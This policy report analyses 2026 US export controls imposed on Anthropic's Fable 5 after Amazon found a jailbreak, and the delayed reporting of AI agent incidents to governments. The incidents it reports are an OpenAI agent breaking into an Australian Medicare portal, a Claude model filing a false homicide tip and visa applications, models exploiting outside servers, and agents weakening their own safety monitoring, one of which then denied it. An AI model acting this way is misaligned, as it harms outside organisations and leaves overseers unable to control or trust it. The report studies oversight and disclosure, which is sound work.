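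On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but with much stronger safeguards against hacking. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said Anthropic had told the government the planned date several times without hearing an objection. Officials later complained that the company had failed to honour the executive order. But the order was a week old, and the voluntary framework it called for did not exist until August.

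The crisis began with a report from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that other companies' models worried him too. At least five more companies called officials that evening or the next morning. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a Politico source who suggested that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, which would make the warning less accidental.

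At 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the letter required a licence to export the models or transfer them inside the United States. American export rules treat giving a foreign national access as an export wherever that person is, so the restriction covered some of Anthropic's employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality and switched off both models for everyone that evening.

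The two sides disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same.

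Repeating a known result is easier than finding an unknown one, so this comparison doesn't settle the question. The commentator thezvi proposed a better experiment. People would try to exploit real, unpatched software that Mythos could exploit but weaker models could not, without knowing where the flaw was. Some would use Fable with Amazon's technique, and others would use the weaker models. If the technique was dangerous, the Fable users should do better. Neither side appears to have published such a test.

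Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem and that the administration had acted reluctantly. Officials called the controls a last resort after hours of talks, according to Fortune (2026). The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused. The government has not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so outsiders can't check either account against its text.

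### What Anthropic's disclosures contributed

Amazon's warning was the immediate cause of the controls. Anthropic's disclosure about its partners probably contributed, because several accounts describe officials as already distrustful when Jassy called. Albergotti (2026) also reports, in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that according to a person familiar with the matter, suspected Chinese access was part of the reason for the controls. Anthropic answered that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. The accounts of the earlier dispute rely heavily on unnamed officials, who had a reason to make a sudden decision look considered.

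Officials objected that Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access before telling the government and had been slow to name them, and one of the names alarmed officials. They weren't angry that the company had been open. Earlier disclosure might have prevented all three complaints. A cynical executive could still notice that the government might have taken longer to find out if Anthropic had kept quiet.

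None of the accounts traces the order to anything Anthropic gave government testers. UK AISI published a post about its own jailbreak three days before the order, and SiliconANGLE said it was unclear whether the post had contributed.

One official's complaint to Axios gives companies a reason to be less candid. The official said Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. Anthropic had acknowledged the risk at launch, writing that no safeguard was likely to be perfect. The official didn't cite that statement, but a lawyer at another company might well advise leaving such a sentence out.

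The Pentagon quarrel may also have influenced the June order. Herrera and Nolan found that it had deepened hostility towards Anthropic among Trump's technology advisers. Sacks and a White House official denied any connection, and there is no direct evidence of one.

Amazon faced almost no consequences for reporting another company's product, apart from jokes among its engineers that it had "snitched", while Anthropic lost its two best models for more than two weeks. Third-party reports are useful to a government because developers have a strong incentive to play down flaws in their own safeguards. But a developer that expects a tester to go to the Treasury may become more selective about who can test its models.

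The administration lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests. It adds that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Before June, CAISI could have publicly confirmed or corrected this account, but it was no longer publishing, so the public learned the government's assessment from Anthropic.

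The immediate effect was to make other companies more cooperative, at least with the White House. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite "optimal". One person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government first. Section 3(c) of the executive order ruled out creating a licence under section 3, but the Commerce Department had relied on a different law.

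That law may not support what the department did. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed the export rules for models used over the internet. Even so, a company with a launch date and impatient customers may prefer to comply rather than wait for a court ruling.

Under the terms for ending the controls, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. It had shared some of this voluntarily for years. But Lutnick's letter lifting the controls made the decision conditional on Anthropic cooperating on future models and reporting malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The Commerce Department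 can impose the controls again if Anthropic stops sharing.

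## What governments were told about AI agent incidents in 2026

To end the June controls, Anthropic made promises about new models, jailbreaks and misuse by customers. That summer, test models at Anthropic and OpenAI also acted on other organisations' websites and servers in ways nobody had asked for. Governments learned of most of these incidents because the companies searched their own records and reported what they found, usually weeks or months later.

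### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November at a senator's request. (Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, which it still was in California.)

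OpenAI found the Medicare portal breach while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face hack in July. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and the security team had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. OpenAI later said that it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

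The notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs. OpenAI wrote that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

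OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia handled it as one. Its staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email about 35 hours after it arrived. After a weekend, they began testing whether the flaw was real. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber defence. This process was sensible for an ordinary vulnerability report but slow for a break-in that had already happened.

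The prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's Sam Altman earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach of Australia's healthcare system at the United Nations on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. OpenAI apologized on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

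### A murder tip and 20 visa applications

Anthropic's best-known incidents that summer involved ordinary web forms. Late on 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

Anthropic had told a Claude model to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system flagged the model's false homicide tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators.

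Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the homicide tip in its test logs on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The next day, it told the State Department that a test model had submitted one non-immigrant visa application in May and 19 in August through the department's public website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a department official said staff had processed none of the applications and the model had not hacked any system.

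Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October. It also describes models that exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic had notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it named none of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public therefore learned about the visa applications from the State Department official.

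Anthropic considered the real-world effects minimal, while the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Both judgements are reasonable. No detective acted on the tip, but Anthropic can't take credit for that, because the police department's spam filter stopped it. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

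### Searching old records

Anthropic had already searched for more serious incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. On 30 July it disclosed that the scan had found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

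That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic noticed them in August while collecting material to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The company reported on 9 September that it had found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

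Less than three weeks later it found the homicide tip. This doesn't contradict the September report, since Anthropic considers false forms much less severe than break-ins. But an official who had read that report would have had no reason to expect a call about visa applications. Which incidents a company reports depends on how serious it thinks an incident must be to warrant telling outsiders.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it added two recent cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*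 (2026).

Congressman Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic that, according to OpenAI's report, an OpenAI team had observed unauthorised communication by its models in late May, but nobody had escalated it. On 10 August he asked Anthropic whether anyone there, or at its testing partner Irregular, had noticed anything similar before 23 July, and whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Anthropic replied but did not answer these questions.

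The May observation makes it harder to say when OpenAI discovered its problem. A reporting deadline might start when an engineer first sees strange network traffic or when a manager understands what it means. If OpenAI had investigated in late May, it might have tightened its controls before the Medicare breach three weeks later, although Casar's letter doesn't establish that the same agents were involved.

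### The delays

The table gives the dates for the best-documented cases. Where a month appears without a day, there seems to be no exact public date.

| Incident | Event | Company's discovery | Notice to those affected | Notice to central government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, through Services Australia; prime minister's office about 19 September | 23 September, by Albanese |
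| Anthropic, homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October | 9 October, by police and Anthropic |
| Anthropic, visa applications | May (1) and August (19) | Late September | 8 October | 8 October, to the State Department; White House by 9 October | 9 October, by a State Department official |
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | No public date | 9 September, by Anthropic |
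| OpenAI, 19 published cases | Mostly May and June | Varies | Varies | Varies | By 16 October, by OpenAI |

These dates give the following delays. The delay for the visa applications assumes that Anthropic found them on 28 September, the day it found the tip.

| Incident | Detection delay | Notification delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days |
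| Homicide tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |
| Visa applications, August | 28–58 days | About 10 days | 38–68 days |
| Visa application, May | 120–150 days | About 10 days | 130–160 days |
| Fourth break-in | 6–8 months | Up to 39 days | Up to 8 months |

In every case the company took longer to notice the incident than to report it. Detection accounts for about 65% of the Medicare delay and 89% of the Philadelphia delay. Under a 72-hour deadline running from discovery, like the one New York will introduce in 2027, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner but still 57 days after the break-in. The Philadelphia police would have heard only six days sooner.

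Australia learned from OpenAI that the breach had happened, how the agent got in and which files it read. Services Australia's own testers confirmed the flaw, but OpenAI's review provided the first assurance about patient records. Philadelphia's police and the State Department both had the false submissions in their systems, but learned from Anthropic that an AI had written them.

Britain is an exception. UK AISI reported an incident of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, so it didn't have to wait for Anthropic to search old transcripts. By contrast, Casar learned about OpenAI's missed warning from the company's published report, and California's attorney general later used OpenAI's publications in his lawsuit.

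### The accord of 29 September

As these cases accumulated, President Trump sought new promises from AI companies. On 29 September, he and six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on frontier AI, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and says federal legislation might follow.

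The accord addresses some of what went wrong that summer. It includes protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Better monitoring should also shorten the detection delay, which was the longer delay in all these cases.

None of these accounts mentions a duty to tell the government about an incident. Under the four layers, a company's monitoring staff could find a break-in, its auditors could examine it and a board could discuss it without anyone contacting an agency. A promise to send the auditors' findings to CAISSI would have changed this. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, which could in principle receive reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling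 companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip the day before the signing and told the police about it eight days after the signing. There is no evidence that the executives at the White House knew about the tip, but the timing shows how little the accord required of a company with an incident to report.

### "Not optional"

The administration's tone changed within two weeks. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. On 9 October the force's leaders disclosed that Anthropic had told them about the "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. They said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this process "is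 not optional."

An announcement by American officials creates a legal duty for private companies only if it rests on a power that Congress has given them or a contract that a court would enforce. The force's leaders cited no statute. They referred to a memorandum of understanding with the frontier developers, which may be the accord of 29 September, but that accord is voluntary and, at most, "morally binding".

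The statement also lacks the details a company would need to comply. It doesn't define "incident", so a developer can't tell whether a false web form counts or only a break-in does. "Immediately" could mean an hour after the first alarm or a day after the investigation ends. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties would apply.

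The government has powers it could use to enforce reporting. In 2024 the Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act to make developers answer a survey, and the Trump administration could try the same for incidents. The department could also restrict a developer's exports, as it did with Anthropic in June. The Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive consumers, might sue a developer that publicly promised to report incidents and then concealed one. But the force's leaders invoked none of these powers. Merken and Scarcella had found the month before that there was no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour.

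The reporting demanded on 9 October was therefore still voluntary under the legal test used throughout this report, although the June order might make companies reluctant to refuse. Anthropic's position differs from that of the other companies because the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on condition that Anthropic kept cooperating.

The force is also a poor substitute for a neutral body like NASA, which receives aviation reports and gives the pilots who file them confidentiality and often leniency. Its co-chairs include the Federal Trade Commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, which had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March. The statement offers no protection from penalties and tells companies to "fully cooperate with federal and state law enforcement authorities". A developer that reports to the force may be informing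 several agencies that could act against it.

The leaders did not say who would run the reporting process, and Michael's part in it, beyond being a co-chair, is unclear. There seems to be no public count of the reports the force had received by early December.

The force told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public", but some of the affected organisations had asked Anthropic not to name them. A company in that position can't satisfy both its victims and the White House, so a workable rule would have to settle whose wishes come first.

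### The October practices

NIST, NSA and CISA published the government's most detailed advice on reporting the same month. They addressed it mainly to organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. They described all ten of its practices as voluntary, while another part of the government was insisting that companies had to report.

Three of the ten practices concern reporting: a company should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. It is useful to list these separately because OpenAI's email to Services Australia served as its notice to both the victim and the Australian government. If OpenAI had also written to Australia's AI Safety Institute, people who understood agents could have learned of the incident on the first day instead of more than a week later. Similarly, a White House briefing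 does not help a police department that has a false witness statement in its records.

To prepare to report well, a company should also set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses in advance, run reporting drills, and create a channel for outsiders to report incidents to it. Such a channel could shorten the detection delay. If Services Australia had spotted the intruder in June, it would have needed to know whom to call at OpenAI.

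The agencies' definition of a control incident is much broader than California's because it doesn't require harm, or even any effect outside the company. Unauthorised communication with outsiders can qualify, as can exploiting a human configuration error, which covers the four break-ins at Anthropic. The Medicare breach was both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. If the agent had stopped after failing to get data from the health institute, OpenAI would probably have had at least a near-miss to record.

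The homicide tip is harder to classify. A control incident requires "significant uninstructed actions", and the definition covers implicit limits as well as explicit ones. The better reading is that the model broke an implicit limit by inventing evidence in a murder case. But Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on random web pages and had not forbidden it to submit forms, so a company reluctant to report such an incident could argue that the model had done what it was asked to do.

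A company could also decide that an incident was too minor to report. The agencies write that some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity, but they list severity scores among the areas that need further work. Until they publish a scale, each developer has to draw up its own. Anthropic considers the false forms much less serious than the break-ins, so whether incidents like the false forms are reported could depend on the scale a developer uses.

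### Australia and Britain respond

Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He also said OpenAI had been constructive and open once the breach was public. His government set up a taskforce and ordered its agencies to carry out a rapid review. The breach has strengthened the government's case for introducing a dedicated AI safety law in 2027, Information Age reports.

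OpenAI and Anthropic appeared before a parliamentary committee in early October. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the breach of Australia's Medicare portal and described new internal measures against rogue agents, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. OpenAI also offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such behaviour. It made the offer after the breach was public, when it had a damaged reputation to repair.

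The emails released in November suggest that Australia also needs to improve how it handles incident reports. Even if a law had required OpenAI to report within a day, the report would have gone to an inbox that staff checked once a day, at an agency that took until the following Tuesday to confirm the flaw. A single contact point, staffed around the clock and able to alert ministers and the AI Safety Institute together, would have saved several days even if OpenAI had acted no differently.

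On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a British AI bill.

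A compact on disclosure, which was still a proposal in early December, could help countries in Australia's position. The Seoul commitments favoured a company's home government, but an agent can break into a server in any country. To improve on them, the compact would have to require developers to notify the country where the damage occurred, and specify how soon and through which office. All five frontier developers are American, so its effect would also depend heavily on whether the United States joined and applied the terms to its own companies.

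### Did self-reporting work?

The companies can fairly argue that voluntary sharing worked. Services Australia had not noticed the intruder in its portal, the Philadelphia police had not noticed the false tip in their spam, and apparently no official had linked the 20 visa applications to Anthropic. These governments might never have found out without the companies' searches. Anthropic and OpenAI went through a very large number of old records looking for embarrassing behaviour and told the victims what they found, though no general American law required them to. Services Australia was also able to close a hole in its server as a result.

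Critics can point to the 29 days OpenAI waited before telling the agency that an outsider could run commands on an Australian government server without a password. There is no sign that anyone else used the flaw, but a criminal could also have found it. OpenAI did not need to finish its investigation to send a two-line warning, and it has since accepted that it should have written sooner. The nine-day delay in the Philadelphia case is easier to defend because the police had no weakness to repair, though a detective could have acted on the tip in the meantime.

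The companies also decided which records to search, which incidents were serious enough to report, how much detail to include and, unless a government spoke first, when to publish. OpenAI's review was a response to the Hugging Face hack, not a routine check. Companies can't report incidents they never noticed, so incomplete internal monitoring limits all such reporting.

On balance, self-reporting worked as a way of discovering these incidents, but it did not warn officials in time to interrupt the agents. They could only investigate afterward and patch a server. Shorter deadlines would fix only part of this problem, because most of the delay came before the companies knew what had happened. Harsh treatment of companies that report incidents could make the problem worse by giving them a reason not to search old logs at all.

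The published cases probably make self-reporting look better than it is, because neither table would include an incident that a company found and kept quiet about, or one that its search missed. Two cases suggest that outside access might help bring more incidents to light. UK AISI reported an incident from a test that it ran itself, and Anthropic found the January break-in only because it was gathering transcripts for METR. Two cases can't establish a rate, but in both, outsiders had access to a company's models or records, or were about to get it.
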